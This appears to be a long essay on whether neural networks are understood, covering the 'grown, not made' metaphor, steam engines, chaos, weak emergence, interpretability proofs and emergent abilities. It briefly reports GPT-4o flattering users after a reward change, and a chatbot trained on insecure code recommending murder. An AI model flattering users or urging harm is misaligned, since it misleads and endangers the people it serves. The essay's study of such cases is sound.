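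The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, distinguishes two things people can mean when they say nobody understands language models. They can mean that nobody knows which abilities will come out of training to predict words, or why those abilities appear. They can also mean that nobody knows how the weights produce the behaviour, even when the behaviour is familiar. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that engineers adjust until it emits the right patterns of exhaust fumes. The engineers then discover that it can also drive, steering sensibly in response to its inputs. They don't know why it learned to drive or which cogs are responsible, and answering one of these questions would not answer the other.

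One reviewer of a paper that Trott submitted objected that more research on how these models interpret words in context was unnecessary because people already know, more or less, how the models work. The other reviewers liked the paper, and Trott doubts that many people share the objection.

People with money at stake have also claimed that the workings of these networks are understood, which is the opposite of the claim Guest and colleagues complain about. If Anyone Builds It says that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack signed the statement. Carmack later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind,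 said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false.

Those who say that nobody understands these networks mostly expect this to change. In April 2025 Amodei confidently predicted that within five to ten years researchers could reliably use interpretability to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the research will ever catch up at its current pace, but they once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way, so they evidently did not think the task impossible. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine that the field was "well ahead of where we were five years ago."

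### "Grown, not made"

Wattenberg compared neural networks to a tomato plant. A gardener waters it and weeds around it, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Amodei makes a similar comparison, and credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the line that these systems are "grown more than they are built". An AI company chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water, the sunlight and perhaps a trellis. In both cases, Amodei argues, the details of what grows are hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards.

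Describing models as "grown" has become standard. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told VandeHei and Allen for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that engineers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they could with traditional software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." Dean Ball, writing in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in October 2026, calls the idea a truism and adds that "it really is true".

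Trott likes that the metaphor of growing a model gives people a role, as farmers have in growing wheat, whereas people have no part in producing dark matter. It also quickly explains how someone can create a thing without fully understanding it. But he objects that it doesn't specify what people fail to understand, or why. He prefers to say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

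The comparison also fails in other ways. Biologists have to work hard to get data from a living plant, whereas Hyperdimensional points out that researchers have perfect information about what happens inside a network. They can also save copies of a network as it trains and study how it developed, which Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, recommends. A unit might begin by responding to the letters "iy", as in "diy", and later come to respond to "do it yourself" as well, a phrase in which those letters never occur together. This would look like an arbitrary mixture in the finished network, but the saved copies would show how one response led to the other. Hyperdimensional cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about how far this approach will go.

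Training also has no good counterpart to a seed. A tomato seed contains the genes that will make it a tomato plant. A network starts with random weights, and although engineers call the number that generates them a "random seed", that number contains nothing about language or chess. What the network learns comes from its data and its objective, and people choose both. Someone who hears only that a company "grew" its model might think the company simply let it develop on its own.

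People wrote the "ideal responses" that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT's later training, according to a passage quoted by Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI also writes, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it "designed ChatGPT's default personality". In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update because the model had begun to flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company admitted that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI had not set out to make the model flatter people, but somebody had decided to reward it for pleasing them.

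In a later case, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which the company had unknowingly given creature metaphors especially high rewards. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the rest. Further training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI did not intend the habit, but it had chosen the rewards that produced it and could find the cause by examining its own decisions. Investigators can sometimes explain in this way why a model acquired a habit without knowing how its weights produce it.

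Breeding may be a better comparison than gardening. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) defines technology as anything that people have designed or shaped to suit their needs, which includes dogs but not wolves. Breeders did not design the sheepdog's brain, but they chose which dogs would have puppies in each generation, and they deserve some of the credit or blame for the result.

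### Steam engines

Amodei calls the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Hyperdimensional disagrees and gives the steam engine as a precedent, because people knew that steam engines worked long before they understood the underlying physics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Only in 1824 did the French engineer Sadi Carnot show that the temperatures between which an engine works set a limit on its efficiency, however well someone builds it. In its later form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is:

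maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

An engine with steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 degrees) can turn at most about 21% of its heat into work. Newcomen could have known every part of his engine without suspecting that such a limit existed. Thermodynamics grew out of questions like Carnot's, so the history gives some support to those who expect a theory of neural networks to come well after the networks themselves.

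But Newcomen understood his engine better than the builders of a language model understand their model. He could have explained how the engine worked, stroke by stroke. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. He knew the procedure but lacked the general theory behind it, while for a trained network people lack much of the procedure as well.

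Amodei's "unprecedented" is therefore fair if he means machines that people assemble from parts, but too strong for technology in general, as his own comparison with plants suggests. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

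## Whether understanding a machine means being able to predict it

Long before language models, people argued over whether programmers can foresee everything their machines do. Ada Lovelace remarked that the Analytical Engine could do whatever people know how to order it to perform. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to this remark as an objection, one version of which was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise.

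Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't calculated enough to know what to expect, or had calculated in a hurry. He might assume that the voltage was the same at two points, forget that he had assumed it, and then get a result he hadn't expected. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise anyone assume that whoever learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. That is false even in arithmetic. Someone who can multiply and knows what a prime number is knows enough to find the two primes whose product is 8,633, but still has to work out that they are 89 and 97.

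Lovelace's remark doesn't conflict with this. Her sentence doesn't contain the word "only", as Turing pointed out in a footnote. In the same notes she wrote that people don't need to work out a formula before giving it to the engine, because knowing the series of operations is enough. She thought the engine might supply results that people could otherwise reach only with a great deal of time, labour and money, if at all. So she knew that people can tell the engine to do a calculation without knowing what the result will be.

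The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* criticises Turing for replacing Lovelace's point about originating things with a different one about surprising him. The criticism is fair to Lovelace, since a calculator that originates nothing can still surprise someone who has misjudged a sum. But Turing's version is the relevant one for neural networks, because people usually cite surprise when they say nobody understands these networks.

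Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, and when given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried. Turing knew how the program worked because he had set it up, but someone who saw only its outputs could collect them for years without learning to predict new ones.

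Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. That is a good description of the people who now train language models.

### A pendulum with two arms

When Guest and colleagues argue that experts understand systems they can't predict, one of their examples is the pendulum. A single pendulum with a small swing is about as predictable as a machine can be. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first, often isn't. *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) gives its equations of motion. For two equal weights on light rods of equal length l, they reduce to:

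α₁ = [−3g sin θ₁ − g sin(θ₁ − 2θ₂) − 2l sin(θ₁ − θ₂) × (ω₂² + ω₁² cos(θ₁ − θ₂))] / D

α₂ = 2 sin(θ₁ − θ₂) × [2g cos θ₁ + 2lω₁² + lω₂² cos(θ₁ − θ₂)] / D

D = l × [3 − cos(2θ₁ − 2θ₂)]

θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the upper and lower rods from the vertical, ω₁ and ω₂ are the speeds at which they turn, α₁ and α₂ are the rates at which those speeds change, and g is the strength of gravity. A physics student can derive all of this from Newton's laws and check it against simple cases. If someone holds both rods straight out to the side and lets go, the angles are 90° and the speeds are zero. The equations then give −g/l for the upper rod and 0 for the lower one, so the upper rod starts to swing down while the lower one at first drops without turning.

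The trouble starts a moment later. Suppose two pendulums start almost identically, with a tiny difference δ₀ between them. When the motion is chaotic, the difference grows roughly as:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The number λ, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. (Strictly, it is an average over unlimited time for an error that starts out vanishingly small. The formula stops working once the error is large, because an angle can't be wrong by more than half a turn.)

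λ depends on the pendulum and on how someone sets it going. Take 5 per second as an example, and suppose that a physicist has measured the starting angle to within a millionth of a radian, where one radian is about 57 degrees. The error reaches a whole radian, which makes the prediction worthless, after:

t = ln(1,000,000) / 5 ≈ 13.8 / 5 ≈ 2.8 seconds

With an instrument a thousand times more accurate, the physicist can predict the motion for ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4, seconds longer. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 1.4 seconds. To predict the motion for a full minute, the physicist would have to know the starting angle to within about 10⁻¹³⁰ radians, which on any rod that fits in a laboratory is a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus. If λ were half as large, the prediction times would double, but a one-minute forecast would still need an accuracy of about 10⁻⁶⁵ radians.

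Physicists also know when to expect chaotic motion in a double pendulum. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, calculated what share of the possible motions is chaotic at different energies. Most motion is regular at low energies. Chaos becomes common as the energy rises, and then regular motion predominates again at still higher energies. Two pendulums with the same energy can move differently, one regularly and the other chaotically, because they started from different positions.

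So Guest and colleagues are right that people can understand a machine without being able to predict it, and surprising behaviour alone doesn't show that nobody understands a network. But the comparison supports little beyond that. Nobody can predict a chaotic pendulum for long because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. A network's input is a text or a list of numbers, which engineers can copy exactly, and anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation. People can explain what each term contributes for the pendulum, but they lack such an account for the network. The equations above contain two constants, g and l, and a physicist can explain the effect of changing either. Kimi K3 has trillions of weights, and for most of them people can find out what a change would do only by trying it.

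### Forecasts that explain nothing

People can also predict things they don't understand. Before training a large language model, engineers often train several small ones and plot how the loss falls as the models grow. The points tend to lie near a smooth curve, and the engineers extend the curve to a model they haven't built yet. They call such a curve a scaling law. A simple version is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ

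L is the loss, N is the number of weights and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A and a are constants that the engineers choose to fit the small models. (Fuller versions add a term for the amount of training data.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the floor E is 1.7, a is 0.3, and a model with 100 million weights has a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above the floor. Multiplying the number of weights by ten divides that excess by 10^0.3, or about 2. A model with a billion weights should therefore have a loss of about 2.2, and one with 10 billion a loss of about 1.95.

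A forecast like this can help a company decide whether to pay for a larger model. But the calculation includes nothing about grammar, arithmetic or anything else the model does with a sentence, and two models that worked in completely different ways could lie on the same curve. Engineers also can't tell from the curve which abilities will come with the lower loss, including those that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

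People can also sometimes predict that an individual answer will be right. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate, so Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing that the next one will be true or close to it. Yet Beisbart also writes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI systems produce particular outputs.

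An engineer can predict everything a network will do by running a copy of it, without learning anything more about how it works. If the copy has the same weights, runs on an identical computer, and receives the same random numbers and the same request, it will give the same reply.

| | People can predict it | People can't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| People understand how it works | A single pendulum with a small swing | A double pendulum in chaotic motion |
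| People don't understand how it works | A language model's reply, for someone who has a copy of the model | Turing's Manchester program, for someone who sees only its replies |

Whether a machine is predictable depends on who is predicting it and what they have access to. A person who downloads a language model can predict its output by running the copy with the same input and settings, without learning anything about how it works.

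### Results that need a simulation

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau considers systems made of many small parts, with a rule for how the parts change from one moment to the next. He calls a large-scale property of such a system weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, such as the starting position, "but only by simulation". This means they have to apply the rule again and again to see what happens, because there is no short cut.

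Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It uses a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a row of three living cells, the two at the ends have one living neighbour each and die. The middle one has two and survives, and the cells directly above and below it have three and come alive. The row turns into a column, and by the same reasoning the column turns back into a row. The pattern is therefore a row after every even number of steps, so we can tell that it will be a row on the millionth step without playing out the steps before it.

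The R pentomino has only two more living cells, but no one knows a comparable short cut for predicting it. It spreads irregularly and produces gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Some patterns in the game grow for ever, and the only known way to find out whether this one does is to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau maintains that weak emergence has nothing to do with human ignorance, because even a calculator far faster than any person would still have to go through the steps. Other philosophers disagree. Wilson objected in 2013 that Bedau's definition can only describe the state of our knowledge, and *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer this by offering another way to read the definition as a fact about the world. On either view, weak emergence requires nothing beyond known operations. Bedau contrasts it with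 a stronger idea of emergence, which he calls "uncomfortably like magic", in which the whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts.

Weakly emergent results are predictable in principle, because anyone can find them by running the simulation. But Bedau grants that a derivation by simulation may be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to understand, and may obscure a simpler explanation. The same is true of a record of every multiplication in one run of a language model.

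People can discover laws about weakly emergent behaviour as well. By running the Game of Life from many random starting grids, they can measure quite accurately how likely a grid is to produce a glider soon. They still won't know why one grid produced a glider and another didn't. A scaling law provides much the same kind of knowledge.

Calling everything a trained network does weakly emergent, in Bedau's sense, would require knowing that there is no short cut for predicting it, and there may be one that nobody has found. Knowing a chess network's search depth, for example, would let someone predict some of its mistakes without running it. Interpretability researchers look for facts of this sort, and each one they find is a reason to stop calling some of the network's behaviour weakly emergent.

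### How long a surprise lasts

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and watch how they behave, had a problem with the word "emergent" in the 1990s. When a bank's accounting program does something unexpected, the programmer sighs and starts debugging. When a group of simulated creatures did so, researchers might solemnly record "emergent behaviour" and move on without looking for the cause. That is how Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, described the situation in 1999. They proposed that researchers use the label only if a system met three conditions:

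- Design: someone has built the system by describing how its parts interact locally.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the whole system does, using different terms from those of the design.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

They tried the test on four cases. In one, a simulated ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. When it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. When it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. After many moves it starts building a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The ant passed the test, and so did a colony of simulated wasps that built realistic nests by following a table of local rules.

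A wall-following robot failed the test for emergence because it had separate routines for seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, and anyone who knew about both could easily work out that it would follow walls. In a simulated flock, each bird steers by three rules: avoid crowding the others, head the same way as its neighbours, and stay close to them. Together the birds flock, part around obstacles and rejoin. Ronald and colleagues considered the flock a clear case of emergence when it was new, in 1987, but thought one could argue that it no longer passed, because film-makers and others had used the technique so widely in computer graphics that it had stopped surprising people.

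The flock's rules hadn't changed, so surprise can't be a property of the machine alone. In later work, Ronald and Sipper (2001) stress how easily an observer can get rid of the surprise by connecting the design with the behaviour. How easily this can be done is a better guide to how well people understand a system than surprise is. An observer who studies the birds' three rules can see roughly why they flock. But people can lose their surprise at a language model through familiarity alone. Many users no longer find it remarkable that a computer writes a passable poem on request, though they haven't learned how it does so.

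The test also doesn't fit trained networks well. People wrote the tables that the simulated wasps follow, so an observer can know the whole design. But an observer can know a trained network's full design and still not know the mechanism it learned.

### Standards of understanding

If neither prediction nor surprise settles whether a machine is understood, another test is needed. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes between transparency of a system's algorithm, of the code that realises it, and of the way that code runs on particular hardware and data. Creel thinks scientists shouldn't settle for using opaque systems as mere instruments, because they have more trouble explaining the results and detecting artefacts, which are results that come from the computing rather than from the thing under study. For instance, a rounding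 error in a climate simulation could look like a change in the weather.

The engineers who train a network have all three kinds of transparency for the training program. They know how gradient descent works, they can read the code, and they can log what happens on each machine. For the trained network, they usually lack only knowledge of the algorithm, which here means the learned mechanism. Guest and colleagues could probably accept that description, and so could kripken. They disagree about whether people who don't know the algorithm can still say they understand the network.

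The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that whether understanding a machine requires predicting it depends on the question. She discusses a model that the economist Thomas Schelling made with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. Each coin stands for a household that wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own kind and moves if fewer are. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no household wanted that. Nobody can say beforehand where each coin will end up, but the rule explains the segregation without that knowledge. It also doesn't matter whether someone runs the model on a computer or with coins on a table.

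This gives Guest and colleagues some support, since it shows that people can understand a system well while ignoring most of its details. But someone has to know which details are safe to ignore. Schelling knew the rule each household followed because he had written it. Sullivan says engineers who design deep networks don't fully know how the networks arrive at their outputs.

Sullivan also separates understanding a model from using it to understand something else. A network called Deep Patient predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records, more accurately than competing models. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about these illnesses from such a network is a lack of evidence connecting it to their real causes, rather than its opacity. With that evidence, a doctor could learn something about diabetes from the network even if it remained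 a black box.

One standard for understanding the network itself is being able to predict what it will do in new cases. Anyone with a copy could do this by running it, so the standard is useful only if it rules that out. This version supports the claim that nobody fully understands language models, because their builders can't tell from the plans what a model will write in answer to a new request. But it is too strict, since physicists understand the double pendulum and often can't predict its motion far ahead.

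Another test of understanding is successful intervention, which means being able to say correctly what will happen if you change part of the machine. Builders do fairly well at this when they intervene in training. OpenAI, for example, could connect its models' habit of mentioning goblins with a reward it had set. Builders do much worse with the finished network. The builder of a chess network wouldn't know which weights to change to make it look fewer moves ahead. This test therefore supports Guest and colleagues on how a network came about, but their critics on how it works now.

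A third possibility is that understanding a machine means having a shorter description of it, and each side can use this to support its view. Guest and colleagues have short descriptions of a network's purpose and architecture. Their critics want a short description of the procedure the network follows. Nobody has one for most large networks, and Gyges doubts that one exists for every network. Brevity alone isn't worth much, though, since "It predicts the next token" is short and true of every language model, good or bad.

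The most demanding standard is rebuilding by hand, which requires someone to write down weights that do the job without training the network. People can do this for exclusive-or and for the staircase that approximates x². No one can do it for a language model, so this standard clearly favours the critics. Guest and colleagues might reply that engineers can rebuild a network by training it again, but engineers can do that without knowing what procedure the network will learn, which is the point in dispute.

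Even a successful reconstruction might work differently from the original. Sullivan points out that there are two standard ways to program factorials. To calculate the factorial of 5, which is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, an iterative program keeps a running product and updates it at each step. A recursive program first needs the factorial of 4, which requires the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1, and then it multiplies its way back up. Both give 120. Writing one of these programs would show that someone understood factorials, but not that they knew how the other program worked.

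### Proofs about a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing a network's learned mechanism helps to prove how well the network performs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models, but with only one layer. Transformers use a calculation called attention to set how much each item in the input counts towards the output. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

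They then worked out how one of the networks did it and checked that the others worked the same way. The network had learned to give each number, on average, about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and then to copy whichever number in the input got the most. If the input is 3, 12, 40 and 41, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention, the 40 gets about 23% and the others get practically none, so the network answers 41.

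The researchers also tested this explanation by removing the part of the attention calculation that depended on the order of the four numbers. If the explanation was right, order shouldn't matter to the attention step. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The copying step was unreliable for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

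Gross and colleagues then wrote proofs, each of which guarantees a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The simplest method is to run the network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Most of their 102 proof strategies used parts of the explanation to avoid checking so many cases. The table shows averages for three of the strategies, with rounded estimates of the amount of calculation.

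| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Treat the network's main paths separately and ignore order | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column measures ignorance. It gives roughly how many independent numbers the explanation leaves undetermined, which the proof must still account for.

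The researchers used what they knew about the mechanism to cut the calculation in the second proof by a factor of about four million, and still guaranteed more than 95%. The shortest proofs guaranteed less, and some of similar length guaranteed practically nothing. This is because an explanation never covers a network completely. It leaves out small effects that look like noise, and whoever writes the proof has to assume that they do as much harm as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of four unexplained parts could shift the score by 1. The shifts might nearly cancel out in practice, but in the worst case they add up to 4 points, so the proof can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues identify the way such errors add up as a key obstacle to these proofs.

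This standard separates the two sides most clearly. Someone who has only what Guest and colleagues list, together with the weights, can check every input and get a perfect guarantee. The researchers found this feasible for inputs of up to four small numbers, and a fifth number would multiply the possible inputs by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about 10⁵²⁰ possible requests of a hundred tokens, so nobody will ever check them all. Any proof about such a model will have to be compact, and in these experiments the compact proofs depended on knowing the learned mechanism. Gross and colleagues add that it is hard to compress an explanation enough using only the architecture or the training procedure, because similar training can produce significantly different weights.

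*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adapts the method to grade explanations of any network. A researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The better the explanation, the higher the guarantee and the less calculation the program needs. This grade is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation satisfying or is surprised by the network.

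The same feature is also a weakness, because a short proof isn't necessarily one that a person can follow. A computer might find a compact proof that a network is at least 99% accurate, but that nobody can understand. The network's owners could then have good reason to rely on it, much as biologists rely on AlphaFold, and still be unable to say how it worked.

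## Surprising results in neural networks and how far they were explained

Three results from the past ten years surprised many people who work on neural networks. Language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly as they grew. Networks big enough to memorise random labels still did well at classifying photographs that weren't in their training data. A chatbot trained to write insecure code began recommending murder to people who hadn't asked about code. Researchers have explained a good part of each result, but only some of their explanations concern what goes on inside the network.

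### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing but larger ones suddenly did better. This was surprising because scaling laws had led people to expect smooth progress. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition is looser than Bedau's weak emergence because it doesn't require that the ability can be found only by running a simulation.

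GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes, almost never added or subtracted three-digit numbers correctly until it had 13 billion weights. Four- and five-digit arithmetic required 175 billion weights. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights to do well on the same kind of arithmetic, so the threshold wasn't a fixed property of the task. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its builders suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and without the redesign they had proposed, so they had guessed wrong about what the design could do.

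Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer (p¹⁰) |
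|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A researcher who gave the first of these models a hundred questions would probably see no perfect answers and conclude that it couldn't do the task. The second model would get about 35 right. Yet the second model only makes one mistake per answer where the first made five, and a model halfway between them would make about three. (Mistakes aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the calculation gives curves much like the published ones.)

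Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a model's score even though the answer is a single letter. Researchers usually give a mark if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

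Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer only as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. Extra test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing ways of marking accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests.

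Researchers have deliberately produced apparent jumps in ability. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reproduced only if its error was below a cut-off they had chosen, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that marking only perfect answers as correct could hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores hardly changed. They still thought the marking was "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose an option. The cut-off in multiple-choice marking removes much of that objection.

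Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts. The paper is more careful, and says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Someone who uses a model to fill in account numbers still has good reason to count an answer as correct only if every digit is right, and for that person the model does go from useless to useful over a short range of sizes.

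The explanation covers the test but not how GPT-3 gets any one digit right. The value of p¹⁰ is the same whether the model carries digits or remembers sums.

### Jumps that a smoother measure doesn't remove

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. One reason is that researchers have found jumps that persist when they use a smooth measure.

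Most studies of scale train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. In one task, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

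Random variation between training runs can make gradual change look sudden. Suppose that 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The success rate has risen modestly, but most runs now succeed where most failed before, so a researcher who trains one model at each size may well see a leap. With another random seed, the same researcher might see steady progress or none.

To check that their marking hadn't created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, a measure with no cut-off, and still found both groups. They also found a real threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs abruptly appeared, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Both sides of the earlier argument were therefore partly right. Some abilities do need a minimum size, but it can be much smaller than the size at which people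 first notice the ability.

In another experiment, they trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model could learn the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, or a cruder rule based on word order. The question examples in the training data fitted both. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. These models all had the same architecture, training data and objective, so nobody could have worked out from those which rule a given model had learned. Testing the model on a few well-chosen sentences was enough to find out.

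In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models during a jump in performance. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, the model sees a string of numbers and then the same string again without its last number, which it has to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models did, though at different times.

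The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right number, which involves no cut-off. The probability stayed very low for a long stretch of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, some of the model's attention heads changed (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer). These heads had spread their attention almost evenly over the text before the jump. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

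That could have been a coincidence, so Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and put them into the copy just before it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The earlier copy then gained most of the ability it had lacked. Unlike p¹⁰, this explanation identifies a change inside the network and shows that the change made a difference.

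They also investigated why such patterns take so long to learn, using a task whose right pattern they knew. The input was a row of 16 ones and zeros, and each output depended on whether three particular places held an odd number of ones. The models' loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time a model found the right places for another output. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right places, the model learned almost immediately. With rows of 32, models hardly ever learned the task in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one place or on all of them.

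Part of the difficulty may be the number of possibilities. There are 560 ways to choose three places out of 16, but more than 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, and only one way to choose them all.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues had seen something similar in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they studied 34 transformers and found that every one with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier parts of a text after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

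These jumps are compatible with smooth scaling laws. Baherwani and colleagues favour a suggestion by Eric Michaud and colleagues that a language model learns many small skills, each of them suddenly. If it learns ten thousand skills at different times, each one lowers the overall loss by a tiny amount, and the total looks like a smooth curve. But all the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion weights and the tasks were elementary, so it is not known whether attention patterns also account for jumps in larger models and harder tasks. No one can yet predict from a model's random starting weights when it will learn to copy.

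### Networks that can memorise nonsense

Statistics courses warn against models with too many adjustable numbers, because a curve flexible enough to pass through every data point will usually fit the noise too, and then do badly on new points. Many neural networks have far more weights than training examples, so by this reasoning they should do badly on new data.

Zhang and colleagues (2016) sharpened the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, and gave each training photograph a class at random, so there was nothing to learn except the list of labels. With the same settings used for the true labels, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly. They were wrong on 90% of new photographs, the error rate expected from guessing. Networks of the same kind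 do well on new photographs when they train on the true labels.

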